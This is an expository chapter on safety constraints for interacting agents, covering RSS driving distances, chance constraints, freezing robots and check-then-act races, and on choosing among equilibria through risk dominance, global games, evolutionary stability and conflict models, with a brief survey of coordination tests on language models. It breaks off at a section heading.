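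The form of the rule also matters when several cars are nearby. Each car sets an upper limit on the agent's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because a driver between two cars might then have to accelerate for one and brake for the other.

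When two cars drive toward each other in the same lane, neither can guarantee safety alone. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS distances, describes responsibility in this case as shared. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s² after the same delay, each needs 65.375 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 130.75 metres. If only one brakes, they can still crash. Under RSS, a car that obeys the rules is guaranteed not to cause an accident, but it can still be involved in one.

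### Allowing a small chance of leaving the safe set

A less strict version of the test, called a *chance constraint*, allows an action if the probability of leaving the safe set is below a chosen limit. In the yard, Lift passes if 1 − r, the chance of a lone lift, is below the limit. At r = 0.95, it passes a 10% limit but fails a 1% limit. An action can pass without being the best one, as when r = 0.855 and Lift passes a 20% limit but Carry has the higher expected value.

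A limit on the risk of each action can still permit a large risk over time. Suppose the worker on the platform wants to stay on square 3, where a push would take her out of the safe set, and somebody pushes her on 0.5% of turns. Staying there for one turn is within a 1% limit. If she stays for 200 turns, the chance of at least one push is 63%. A push would move her to square 1, but she would fall only if a second push came before she got away, so each turn on square 3 carries about a 1 in 40,000 chance of a push that ends in a fall. A designer has to decide which of these probabilities to limit, and over how long.

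Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, limit the share of time that a car spends outside its safety envelope. In their tests, the envelope is a safe distance much like the RSS gap. They chose this measure partly because human drivers collide too rarely (a probability of about 10⁻⁷) for a planner to estimate collision risk by sampling possible futures. In their example, a car has four possible futures with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, in which it spends 2/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 of the time outside the envelope. Weighting each share by its probability gives a violation risk of 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35.

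Their planner maximises expected reward while keeping the violation risk at or below a limit β and the estimated collision risk close to zero. It considers 16 hypotheses about how much distance each nearby driver wants to keep, and updates their probabilities as it observes traffic. Its search through possible futures concentrates on the moves by other drivers that would cause the most trouble.

Bernhard and Knoll simulated 100 attempts to enter a crowded freeway and 100 left turns across two busy lanes, with six seconds for each. As β rose, their planner succeeded more often and more quickly than three others. On the freeway, it used almost exactly the violation time it was allowed for any β below 0.8, which made the limit easy to interpret. In the left turn, a low β kept the car from entering the intersection.

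Collisions appeared when β was 0.6 or more. A version of the planner that knew how the other drivers would behave had none, so the collisions resulted from wrong predictions that the envelope no longer covered. On the freeway, the planner avoided collisions with β at 0.4 or below, and human drivers changing lanes violate safe distances roughly 10% to 40% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but 100 attempts without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 2% or 3%, which is far higher than the rate for human drivers. The measure also treats a gap one metre too short the same as one 20 metres too short.

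A planner that limits risk may also have to prepare for two different opponents. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) shows that the opponent who most reduces an agent's reward need not be the most dangerous one. Suppose a car is trying to merge into a lane. One driver might block it, which gives the car a reward of 2 and a safety score of 1. Another might let it start and then close the gap, which gives it a reward of 8 and a safety score of 0.6. The car needs a safety score of at least 0.8 against both drivers.

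The usual method adds the two measures, with a weight on safety, and plans against the opponent who makes the total lowest. With a weight of 10, the totals are 12 for the first driver and 14 for the second, so the planner prepares for the first driver, finds a safety score of 1 and misses the danger from the second. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a heavy penalty for any shortfall in safety. With a penalty of 100 per point, the second driver's total is 8 − 20 = −12, so the planner prepares for that driver.

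### When no move passes the test

A safety test can rule out everything an agent might usefully do. Suppose every driver in a lane is travelling at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the 40.4-metre gap. A five-metre car merging at the same speed needs 40.4 metres in front and 40.4 behind, or almost 86 metres in total, so it can never merge. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, after robots that stop in a crowd because every path forward might cross somebody else's. Bernhard and Knoll call the same problem in cars the freezing vehicle symptom.

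Better prediction won't help the merging car if the predictions leave out how others respond to it. The car could know exactly where every other car would be if it stayed out of the lane, and still find the gaps too small. The proposed remedy is to model cooperation by predicting that the driver behind will slow down once the merging car signals. RSS allows this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car must never make others change their motion, because such a car would block traffic.

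Such a model can be wrong. One of the planners that Bernhard and Knoll used for comparison assumed that other drivers gave some weight to its goals, and it succeeded in far fewer than a quarter of attempts. This suggests that watching what each driver does works better than assuming how cooperative they all are. It isn't strong evidence against modelling cooperation, though, because the planner assumed a weight of only 0.1 and the simulated drivers followed an ordinary car-following formula.

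An agent can also benefit from cooperation without depending on it for safety. A worker pushing a trolley toward a busy path can roll forward slowly and cross if the next person makes room, as long as she can still stop short of the path if he doesn't. Her policy passes the strict test because she can avoid harm whatever he does, and it still lets her cross when others make room.

A machine that always gives way may make people less considerate. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models repeated meetings between human drivers and automated cars on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. Each car either yields or pushes on. The human drivers gradually switch to whichever choice has been giving them better results, without considering the small chance of a crash. The table gives the values for one of the four kinds of encounter.

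| | Average reward | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both yield** | 65.5 each | 0.078% |
| **One yields, the other pushes on** | 17.9 and 96.8 | 0.109% |
| **Both push on** | −69.2 each | 0.147% |

A human driver facing an automated car that always yields gets 96.8 by pushing on and 65.5 by yielding. Zhang and colleagues prove that all human drivers push on in the long run. The chance of a crash then rises from about 0.078% to 0.109%, because the automated car keeps having to leave the paved road.

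If the automated cars yield about 73.6% of the time, human drivers get the same average payoff, 52.9, whether they yield or push on. Zhang and colleagues propose having the automated cars yield slightly less often than this until all the human drivers have learned to yield. With their numbers, the chance of a crash settles at about 0.086%, roughly a fifth lower than when the automated cars always yield.

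Always yielding was still the safest policy in two of the four kinds of encounter, including a high-speed lane change in which it is more dangerous for both cars to slow down than for one to keep going. The human drivers were simulated, and real drivers may care more about avoiding crashes. The proposal also requires the automated car to ignore its safety distance in about a quarter of encounters, which a safety test would forbid. In this model, the test makes each encounter safer given how people behave now, but it can change how they behave later.

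### Action sets that depend on other people's choices

In an ordinary game, other agents affect the payoff of an action but not whether it is available. Safety tests often break this assumption, because the speeds available to the rear car depend on what the front car does. The economist Gerard Debreu analysed games of this kind in 1952. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each agent's choice is available given what the others choose, and no agent could do better with another available choice.

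Suppose two workers put loads on a hoist that can hold 100 kg, and each wants to send up as much as possible. If one loads 30 kg, the other may load up to 70. Any two loads that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, including 50 and 50, 90 and 10, and 100 and 0. The theory doesn't specify which of these the workers should aim for. If they load at the same time and each puts on 60 kg, the hoist breaks. The theory assigns no payoff to this outcome because the combination isn't allowed.

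A strict safety test doesn't help either. If the other worker might load up to 100 kg, a worker can be sure of safety only by loading nothing, so two careful workers will send the hoist up empty. A rule that nobody may load more than 50 kg solves the problem, because any load up to 50 kg is then safe as long as both obey. The rule wastes some capacity when one of them has little to send.

This rule is a social law, since it leaves each worker a choice of loads. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) gives a way of finding such restrictions. It starts with the states that the players can keep safe by working together and bars both from any move that leaves this set. On the loading platform, all six squares are safe if people cooperate. The rule would forbid stepping off the edge or pushing anyone over it. The worker could then use squares 1 and 2, which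 she has to avoid when she can't rely on others to obey.

A social law can also be more stable than an instruction to do a single action. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, proves this for agents who follow the worst-case rule, using a game with four actions. Suppose two workers each get 1 if they both keep to actions A and B. Against A, D yields 3 and C yields 0. Against B, C yields 3 and D yields 0. If the partner must always do A, the worker can safely switch to D and gain 2. If the partner may do either A or B, both C and D might yield 0, so a worst-case worker obeys. A worker who maximises expected value and thinks A and B equally likely would still break the rule, because D averages 1.5.

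Tennenholtz also shows that some games have no stable social law. Even when one exists, it can be hard to find, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes manageable if one agent has far fewer actions than the other.

### When the check is out of date

An action that correctly passes a safety test can still be unsafe if something changes before it happens. Fernandez (2026) analyses this problem for software agents in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*. In one of his examples, a program checks that an account holds enough money and approves a transfer, but another transaction lowers the balance before the transfer goes through. In his proof, likewise, a check approves an action, somebody else changes the state, and the action then happens in a state where the check would have refused it.

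Fernandez argues that better rules or more information can't close this gap, because the check was correct when the program made it. Checking again just before acting only shortens the gap. Passing the decision to a supervisor doesn't remove it either, since things can change between the supervisor's approval and the action. The only complete solution is to make the check and the action a single step that nobody can interrupt, for example by locking the account until the transfer is finished. Fernandez recommends his own protocol for this, but his general argument doesn't depend on it.

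The worker on the platform faces the same problem. Suppose she checks her position and finds she is on square 5, where a step toward the edge is safe. Before she moves, somebody pushes her to square 4. The step now takes her onto the ice at square 3, and another push sends her to square 1, outside the safe set.

A program can lock an account so that nothing changes between a check and the action that follows, but people can seldom do this in the physical world, though a foreman can close the gate while a crate is in the air. They can instead limit how much can change in that time and allow for it. If the worker knows that she might be pushed once between checking and moving, she can treat square 5 as square 4 and not step toward the edge. Fernandez's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a check that never refuses an action that is admissible at that moment, and her check sometimes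 refuses one. The RSS formula makes a similar allowance with its half-second delay, which accounts for 15.4 of the 40.4 metres.

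## Risk dominance and the choice of the safer equilibrium

The workers at the hoist had many equilibria to choose from, and neither could tell which one the other had in mind. The crate example has fewer equilibria but the same difficulty. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. In the yard, payoff dominance favours the joint lift, while risk dominance favours carrying because an agent loses more by deviating from it.

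### Comparing deviation losses

An agent's *deviation loss* at an equilibrium is what she would lose by changing her choice while the other agent keeps his. In the yard, this is 1 for a worker who abandons a joint lift and 7 for one who abandons joint carrying. When two players have two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026, *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*). The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for lifting and 7 × 7 = 49 for carrying, so carrying risk-dominates, although a joint lift would give each worker 2 more.

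In a symmetric game, the product test gives the same result as the even-chance test, which sets r at 1/2. Here, Carry comes out ahead on the even-chance test by 7.5 to 4.5.

A worker who reasons this way still maximises expected value, and her caution comes entirely from her belief about her partner. Better pay could therefore make her lift. If a joint lift paid 16, the losses would be 8 and 7, and lifting would become risk-dominant, with an expected payoff at even odds of 8, against 7.5 for not lifting.

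Deviation losses leave out how much each worker gains from the other's choice. Suppose the manager pays each worker a bonus of 100 whenever her partner lifts. A joint lift is now worth 109 to each and joint carrying is still worth 7. But a worker who switches alone still loses 1 from a joint lift and 7 from joint carrying, so carrying is still risk-dominant. Carrying makes sense for one worker choosing alone, since her own lifting doesn't earn her the bonus, but it looks like poor advice for two people agreeing on what to do.

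### Beliefs behind the test

*Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games* (Lahiri, 2026) presents risk dominance in terms of a belief that the other player's probability of choosing an action is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Lifting is better only if the other player's probability of lifting is above 7/8, so under this belief there is a 1-in-8 chance that lifting is the right choice.

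Lahiri asks why a worker who knows her partner's habits should treat all values of r, the probability that her partner takes the risky action, as equally likely. He lets her give more weight to the upper half of the range. In his own example, a stag hunt in which the risky action is best when r is above 2/3, putting seven-eighths of the weight on the upper half gives that action about a 58% chance of being best. In the crate example, thinking that a partner will probably lift is far from enough to justify Lift, which is best only when r is above 7/8. Even with all the weight on the upper half, there is only a 25% chance of that, and Lift averages 6.75 against 7.75 for Carry.

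The even-chance test and the product test can disagree when the players have different payoffs. Suppose the partner would lose 10 by leaving a joint lift and only 1 by leaving joint carrying. The products are 1 × 10 = 10 for lifting and 7 × 1 = 7 for carrying, so lifting is risk-dominant. But the first worker's payoffs haven't changed, so at even odds she would still carry. If each worker applied the even-chance test separately, the partner would lift and the first worker would carry, which isn't an equilibrium.

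A belief about the partner's beliefs does lead to the product test. Suppose the first worker doesn't know how likely her partner thinks she is to lift, and treats every probability as equally likely. The keen partner will lift if that probability is above 1/11, so the first worker puts the chance that her partner lifts at 10/11, or about 91%, and decides to lift. By the same reasoning, the partner gives the first worker only a 1/8 chance of lifting, but that is above 1/11, so the partner lifts as well. In the original crate game, each worker would give the other a 1/8 chance of lifting, and both would carry.

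### How much interference a joint lift can stand

Interference gives a worker a reason for caution even if she knows exactly what her partner intends. Suppose the foreman stops each attempted lift with probability ε, independently for the two workers, and that a worker he stops takes a light load instead. (The jostled worker earlier dropped the crate and got nothing.) If the partner intends to lift with probability q, she in fact lifts with probability r = q(1 − ε). The worker's own chance of being stopped doesn't matter to the comparison, because she then gets what carrying would have paid. She should therefore try to lift when q(1 − ε) is at least 7/8, which means

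q ≥ 7 / (8(1 − ε)).

The probability that the partner intends to lift must be at least 0.893 when ε is 2%, 0.921 when it is 5% and 0.972 when it is 10%. Above ε = 1/8 the required probability exceeds 1, so even complete trust in the partner is not enough, and the joint lift is no longer an equilibrium.

Interference also weakens the joint lift well before that point. The loss from abandoning it becomes (1 − ε)(1 − 8ε), while the loss from abandoning joint carrying becomes 7(1 − ε). When ε is 5%, these losses are 0.57 and 6.65, a ratio of almost 1 to 12, compared with 1 to 7 without interference.

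Just past the limit, the workers face a different problem. The table shows what one worker gets on average when ε is 20%.

| | The other tries to lift | The other carries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Try to lift** | 7.32 | 1.4 |
| **Carry** | 7.8 | 7 |

Both workers would be better off if both tried to lift (7.32 each) than if both carried (7 each), but whatever the other does, each does better by carrying. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises whenever ε is between 1/8 and 1/4. Reassuring each other about their intentions won't help, but a large enough penalty for carrying would, and so would getting the foreman to stop fewer lifts. When ε is above 1/4, both workers are better off if both carry.

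These limits depend on the foreman stopping the workers separately. If he stops both at once by shutting the gate, nobody ends up alone at the crate, and the threshold for q stays at 7/8 however often he does it. A supervisor who has to interrupt joint work therefore harms cooperation less by stopping everyone than by pulling one person away.

*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) uses the term *basin of attraction* for the range of beliefs about the other player that make an action the best choice. Lift's basin runs from 7/8 to 1, so its size is 1/8. An action is risk-dominant in a symmetric game if its basin is larger than one half. The size of the basin is also the highest rate of interference at which joint action remains an equilibrium, provided that failed attempts result in the safe action. If lifting were risk-dominant, lifting together would remain an equilibrium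 even if half of all attempts failed.

### Why small doubts about payoffs favour the safer choice

So far the even chance has been an assumption. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive the risk-dominance criterion from uncertainty about the payoffs. In a *global game*, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through an example with two investors.

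| | The other invests | The other stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Invest** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

If both investors knew θ exactly, each would do best to invest when θ was above 1 and to stay out when θ was below 0, whatever the other did. For θ between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, one with both investing and one with both staying out. Instead, each investor sees a private signal equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, every value of θ is equally likely, so each investor's best estimate of θ is her own signal.

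Suppose σ is 0.1. The argument rules out choices step by step:

1. An investor whose signal is below 0 stays out, because investing would lose money on average even if the other were sure to invest.
2. Somebody whose signal is slightly above 0 knows that the other has almost an even chance of a signal below 0, and would then stay out. Investing isn't worth that risk for any signal below about 0.15.
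3. Both can work this out, so each expects the other to stay out below 0.15. This rules out investing below about 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and so on up to 1/2.
4. The same reasoning works down from the top. An investor whose signal is above 1 invests. That makes investing best above 0.85, then 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, and so on down to 1/2.

Only one strategy survives, which is to invest if the signal is above 1/2. An investor whose signal is exactly 1/2 gives the other an even chance of having a higher signal, and therefore of investing. Investing is then worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so she is indifferent. An investor whose signal is further from the cutoff can be almost certain what the other will do. If θ is 0.4 and σ is 0.01, both will almost certainly stay out, although investing together would have paid each of them 0.4.

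The crate game is equivalent to the investors' game. Choices depend only on the differences in payoff between actions, and Lift beats Carry by 1 if the partner lifts and loses to it by 7 if she doesn't. Dividing by 8 gives 1/8 and −7/8, which is the investors' game with θ = 1/8. That is far below the cutoff of 1/2, so workers with slightly noisy estimates of the payoffs will carry. They would need a bonus of 3 for each attempt at lifting, whatever the partner did, to reach the cutoff.

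The outcome is the same for any small σ above zero, but a smaller σ takes more steps of reasoning. With σ at 0.1, a worker whose signal is 1/8 can rule out lifting at the second step. With σ at 0.01, each step rules out lifting for a narrower range of signals, and she needs about eight steps. Morris and Shin offer the result as a shortcut for predicting what will happen, without claiming that people reason this way. With many investors, the shortcut is to choose as if the share of others who invest were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

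The argument also requires that each action be best at some payoffs, regardless of what the other agent does. Suppose the only uncertainty in the yard is about the value of a joint lift. If that value might be below 8, the chain can start from low values, and it rules out lifting for any estimate below 15. But no value makes lifting best against a partner who carries, so the chain can't start from high values, and carrying together remains an equilibrium however valuable the joint lift is.

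The information must also be mostly private. If the manager announces the payoffs to the whole yard, each worker knows what her partner has heard, so the doubts don't arise. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* notes that results of this kind depend on how precise private signals are relative to public ones. Morris and Shin use the same point to explain why financial markets can react strongly to an announcement that only repeats the obvious, since traders learn from it what other traders now know.

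Global games are a more persuasive model of strangers with private impressions of a risk than of two workers who can both read the pay sheet. Interference may be one of the situations they fit better, since each worker has to judge for herself how likely the foreman is to step in. Morris and Shin also mention a link to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, where a little doubt about the other side can have large consequences.

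### Rare mistakes in a large crew

Another argument for risk dominance assumes much less reasoning by the agents. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population whose members gradually adopt whatever has been working but occasionally do something else. Peyton Young published a similar analysis the same year.

Workers in a crew of 100 pair up at random each round. Each worker expects her partner to lift with a probability equal to the share of the crew who lifted in the previous round, and makes the best choice given that expectation. Occasionally, a worker makes a mistake and does the opposite. If at least 88 workers lift, everybody will want to lift in the next round; otherwise, everybody will want to carry. It therefore takes 13 simultaneous mistakes to move the crew from lifting to carrying, but 88 to move it back. As mistakes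 become rarer, the chance of 88 at once shrinks far faster than the chance of 13, and the share of time the crew spends carrying approaches 100%. An equilibrium that keeps a positive share of the time as mistakes become vanishingly rare is *stochastically stable*.

The "long run" can be very long. If each worker errs independently 5% of the time, at least 13 of the 100 will err in the same round about once every 700 rounds. At 1%, this happens about once every 30 billion rounds, so a crew that starts by lifting will in practice keep lifting. The argument can therefore be used to predict behavior only when the group is small, mistakes are fairly frequent, or workers respond mainly to a few neighbors.

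The mistakes also have to be similarly likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this because, if mistakes are really experiments, people who already have the best outcome have less reason to experiment than people stuck with a worse one. In their example, leaving the better equilibrium takes mistakes by 40% of a large population, and leaving the risk-dominant one takes 60%. They set the mistake rate at ε near the risk-dominant equilibrium and at ε raised to a power a near the better one. The better equilibrium is selected in the long run if a is above 3/2. If ε is 1%, a power of 3/2 gives a mistake rate of 0.1% near the better equilibrium.

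More generally, Bergin and Lipman prove that suitable mistake rates can bring the population close to any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. The result in favour of risk dominance survives if the rates differ only by a constant factor, such as 10. To overturn it, the mistake rate near the better equilibrium has to shrink faster than the rate near the other one, by a large enough margin. The result is harder to overturn in the crate example than in theirs. Leaving the joint lift takes an eighth of the crew and leaving joint carrying takes seven-eighths, so a would have to exceed 7. With ε at 1%, mistakes near the joint lift would have to be rarer than one in 100 trillion.

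Physical interference is a kind of mistake that depends on the state. A foreman who stops lifts can push the crew out of lifting, but he never causes a worker to lift who meant to carry. If he is the only source of mistakes, the crew can switch to carrying and never switch back. How soon this happens depends on what the workers can see. If he stops 5% of lifts and they see only how many crates went up, a morning with 13 failures will make everyone carry from then on. If they can tell a stopped partner from an unwilling one, they will remember that everyone still meant to lift, estimate r at 0.95, and keep lifting.

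Which equilibrium people reach also depends on how they revise their choices. Workers who copy whoever did best, rather than working out a best reply, can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

### Populations with different attitudes to risk

Both arguments assume agents who care only about average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues change this in the evolutionary model, which moves it from guarded belief to a different decision rule. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at

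(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where a positive β gives extra weight to good results and a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. When the payoff-dominant equilibrium and the worst-case choice differ, sufficiently risk-seeking agents end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse ones at the worst-case choice.

In the yard, their formula gives a threshold of 87.5% when β is 0, over 99% when β is −0.5 and 50% when β is about 0.47, so a crew would need a β above about 0.47 to favour lifting in the long run. A worker with that β has a strong taste for risk and would value an even gamble between 0 and 9 at about 7.6.

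Mixed populations can do worse than uniform ones. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) analyse a stag hunt in which the risky action pays 4 if the other player also takes it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action pays 3 if the other player takes the risk and 2 otherwise. In their example, the 30% of agents who are risk-seeking (β = 2) settle on the risky action, and the 70% who are risk-averse (β = −0.5) settle on the safe one. In a population of 100, three mistakes can move everyone from playing safe to this split, but moving back takes 28. The average payoff in the split is 1.97, compared with 2 when everyone plays safe and 4 when everyone takes the risk.

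A designer or trainer might try to fix this by making more of the agents risk-seeking. If all 100 start out maximising expected value, 34 have to become risk-seeking before the better equilibrium prevails, and changing too few can leave the population split and worse off than before. By the same formulas, more than three-quarters of the crew would have to change in the crate example.

The changed agents may also end up worse off. In the split population, the risk-seeking agents average 1.2 and the risk-averse ones 2.3. In the yard, a worker with β at 2 would lift even if she thought there was only a 3% chance that her partner would help. Making agents risk-seeking may help them coordinate, but it also makes them take bad gambles whenever the others haven't changed or somebody keeps stopping them.

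### The case for the better equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in 1988. According to Lahiri, Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. The original ranking has obvious appeal because the two workers have no conflict of interest, both can see that 9 is more than 7, and each can see that the other sees it. It would be strange for two sensible people in this position to end up with 7 each.

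A worker can see that a joint lift is better for both without being 7/8 sure that the other will lift. If each thinks the other follows payoff dominance, both lift, and if each thinks the other follows risk dominance, both carry, so either belief turns out to be correct. To decide which to hold, a worker needs evidence about how people like her partner behave, and the theory doesn't provide it.

Payoff dominance also ignores what happens to someone who lifts alone. If a lone lift crushed the worker's foot, giving her a payoff of −1,000, the joint lift would still be payoff-dominant, but she would need to be over 99.9% sure that her partner would lift too. A foreman who stopped one attempt in a thousand would be enough to rule out the joint lift.

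Choosing the payoff-dominant equilibrium can be reasonable even when its basin is smaller than one half. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* cites a model in which people weigh the effort of thinking one step further against the benefit, and some of them reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium even then. The model suggests that risk dominance is a rough guide to where coordination becomes difficult rather than a requirement of rationality.

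### When a promise to lift is worth believing

Aumann doubted that workers could reach the better equilibrium by promising each other to lift, because even a worker who plans to carry wants her partner to lift. His objection depends on the payoffs. If carrying yielded 7 whatever the partner did, a worker who planned to carry would gain nothing by lying. Lifting would also be easier to justify, since it would require an r of only 7/9.

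The table compares the crate with other games of this type. Two come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and a third is a four-player stag hunt from *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026). In the stag hunt, the risky choice yields 10 if all four players make it and 0 otherwise, while the safe choice always yields 3. The failure rates assume that a failed attempt at the risky choice results in the safe one.

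| Game | Chance needed that each other player takes the risk | Highest failure rate for joint action | Does a player who plays safe want others to take the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crate | 87.5% | 12.5% | Yes (8 against 7) |
| Two-player stag hunt, standard | 66.7% | 33.3% | Yes (3 against 2) |
| Two-player stag hunt, risky | 75% | 25% | Yes (4 against 3) |
| Bergin and Lipman's example | 60% | 40% | No (4 against 6) |
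| Four-player stag hunt | 66.9% | 33.1% | Indifferent (3 either way) |

Aumann's doubt applies fully only where the entry in the last column is "yes". In Bergin and Lipman's example, someone who intends to play safe is better off if others do too, and so has a reason to be honest about that intention.

Even a partner who honestly promises to lift will do so only with probability 1 − ε, because someone may interfere. In Charness's experiment in Barcelona, 88.8% of the senders who announced the risky choice then made it, which was just enough to justify trusting them. If interference had stopped even one in 50 of those attempts, the rate would have fallen to 87%, and receivers would have done better to ignore the messages. A promise in the yard is therefore more useful if it also covers the foreman, for example "I've asked him, and he's staying in the office until noon."

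### What people do, and tests on language models

Without communication, students in Barcelona mostly made the choices that risk dominance predicts, but 29% of their choices were for the better equilibrium, although its basin of attraction was only 1/8. The payoffs were in money, so some of the caution may reflect the students' attitude to risk and not their beliefs about each other.

Coordination is harder in larger groups. In 1990, the economist John Van Huyck and colleagues introduced an experiment on this, the *weakest-link game*, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a version with ten players. Each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and gets twice the lowest effort in the group minus her own. Every outcome in which all ten choose the same effort is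 an equilibrium, from all choosing 0, which gives each player 0, to all choosing 10, which gives each player 10.

Suppose each of the others will choose either 10 or 0. Full effort is worthwhile on average only if there is at least an even chance that all nine choose 10, so each must choose 10 with a probability of at least about 93%. With two players, 50% would be enough. The risk of interference compounds in the same way. If a stopped player contributes nothing, full effort by all ten remains an equilibrium only while each player's chance of being stopped is below about 7.4%, compared with 50% for a pair.

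Players in these experiments generally lower their effort over time. *Cooperative Profiles* summarises earlier work, including Van Huyck's, as showing average efforts of about 3 or 4 within 5 to 10 rounds. This decline fits risk dominance, which favours zero effort here, but it also fits simple learning, because a player who sees that the lowest effort was 2 learns that anything she put in above 2 was wasted. We can't tell from the decline alone what the players believed at the start.

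Researchers now also give such games to language models. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* has four models play five rounds. Each model can broadcast one word before choosing and can see everything that happened in earlier rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the two-player stag hunts from the table among its tests. These games require less trust than the crate, and in the four-player game a model that plays safe has no reason to mislead the others. Success in the four-player game would therefore be weak evidence that the same models could succeed with the crate.

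*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on stag hunts, Prisoner's Dilemmas and other games. Interventions drawn from game theory improved socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31%, but that figure covers games with different problems. A penalty can help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting, while players in a stag hunt may need only a reason to trust each other.

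*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) examines how well language models coordinate when somebody systematically corrupts the public information they rely on. False information can do the same damage as physical interference without any physical contact. A worker who hears a false report that her partner carried yesterday will lower r just as she would if the foreman had really stopped the lift.

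## When interference is a deliberate move by a rival

The workers at the crate can fail each other, but neither has any reason to attack the other. Doubt is more dangerous between rivals who can disable each other, because each may strike to avoid being struck. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

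### How a small fear can grow

Schelling tried to work out whether such fears can build on each other when both sides think clearly. In his model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. If h is below 1, neither side wants to start a fight. He then supposes that each side has a known probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or by mistake. Against such a rival, attacking is worth (1 − P)h and refraining is worth (1 − P) − Ph, so refraining is better as long as

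P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for both sides, refraining is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so neither side decides to attack. If one side's P is 0.8, attacking is worth 0.1 to the other side and refraining −0.2, so the other side attacks. The first side can predict this, so it attacks too.

In this model, as long as both sides know the two probabilities, the danger is either large enough to make someone strike or has no effect on their decisions, so fear doesn't build up gradually.

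The case is different if people act from nervousness. Suppose each gunman's chance of firing is 5% plus half the chance he assigns to the other firing. Both chances then settle at 10%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 50%.

Calm people can get into the same position if they rely on imperfect warnings. Suppose h is 0.9, so a side should strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. Its lookout reports 99% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If the side initially puts the chance of an attack today at 1 in 1,000, an alarm raises its estimate to 9%, and it waits. If it starts at 1 in 500, an alarm raises the estimate to about 17%, and it strikes. It will therefore attack by mistake on about 1% of days. Its rival, with a similar lookout, has more to fear and will also strike when it hears an alarm. Each side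 then faces about a 1.2% chance of being attacked each day, six times the original 1 in 500.

### Two reasons to attack

Suppose two rival crews share a hoist. Each crew can either let the other take its turn or seize the hoist and lock the other out. The payoffs below are the same as in the crate game, with refraining in place of lifting.

| | The rival refrains | The rival attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
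| **Refrain** | V = 9 | S = 0 |
| **Attack** | F = 8 | W = 7 |

V is the value of lasting peace, F the value of striking first, W the value of a fight that both start at once, and S the value of suffering a surprise attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use payoffs of this form and assume that F is above W and W is above S. They distinguish two reasons to attack:

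- The *predatory incentive*, F − V, is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful rival. For the crews it is −1.
- The *pre-emptive incentive*, W − S, is the loss a side avoids by attacking a rival who attacks. For the crews it is 7.

Peace is an equilibrium if neither side has a positive predatory incentive, so that V is at least F for both. Fighting is always an equilibrium too, because W is above S. If the rival attacks with probability p, refraining is at least as good as attacking when (1 − p)(V − F) ≥ p(W − S), which means

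p ≤ (V − F) / [(V − F) + (W − S)].

For the crews, this limit is 1/8. Schelling's condition is the special case in which V = 1, F = h, W = 0 and S = −h.

Peace is risk-dominant if the product of the two sides' values of V − F exceeds the product of their values of W − S. For the crews, as for the workers at the crate, the products are 1 and 49. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, but attack is risk-dominant.

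### What counts as caution

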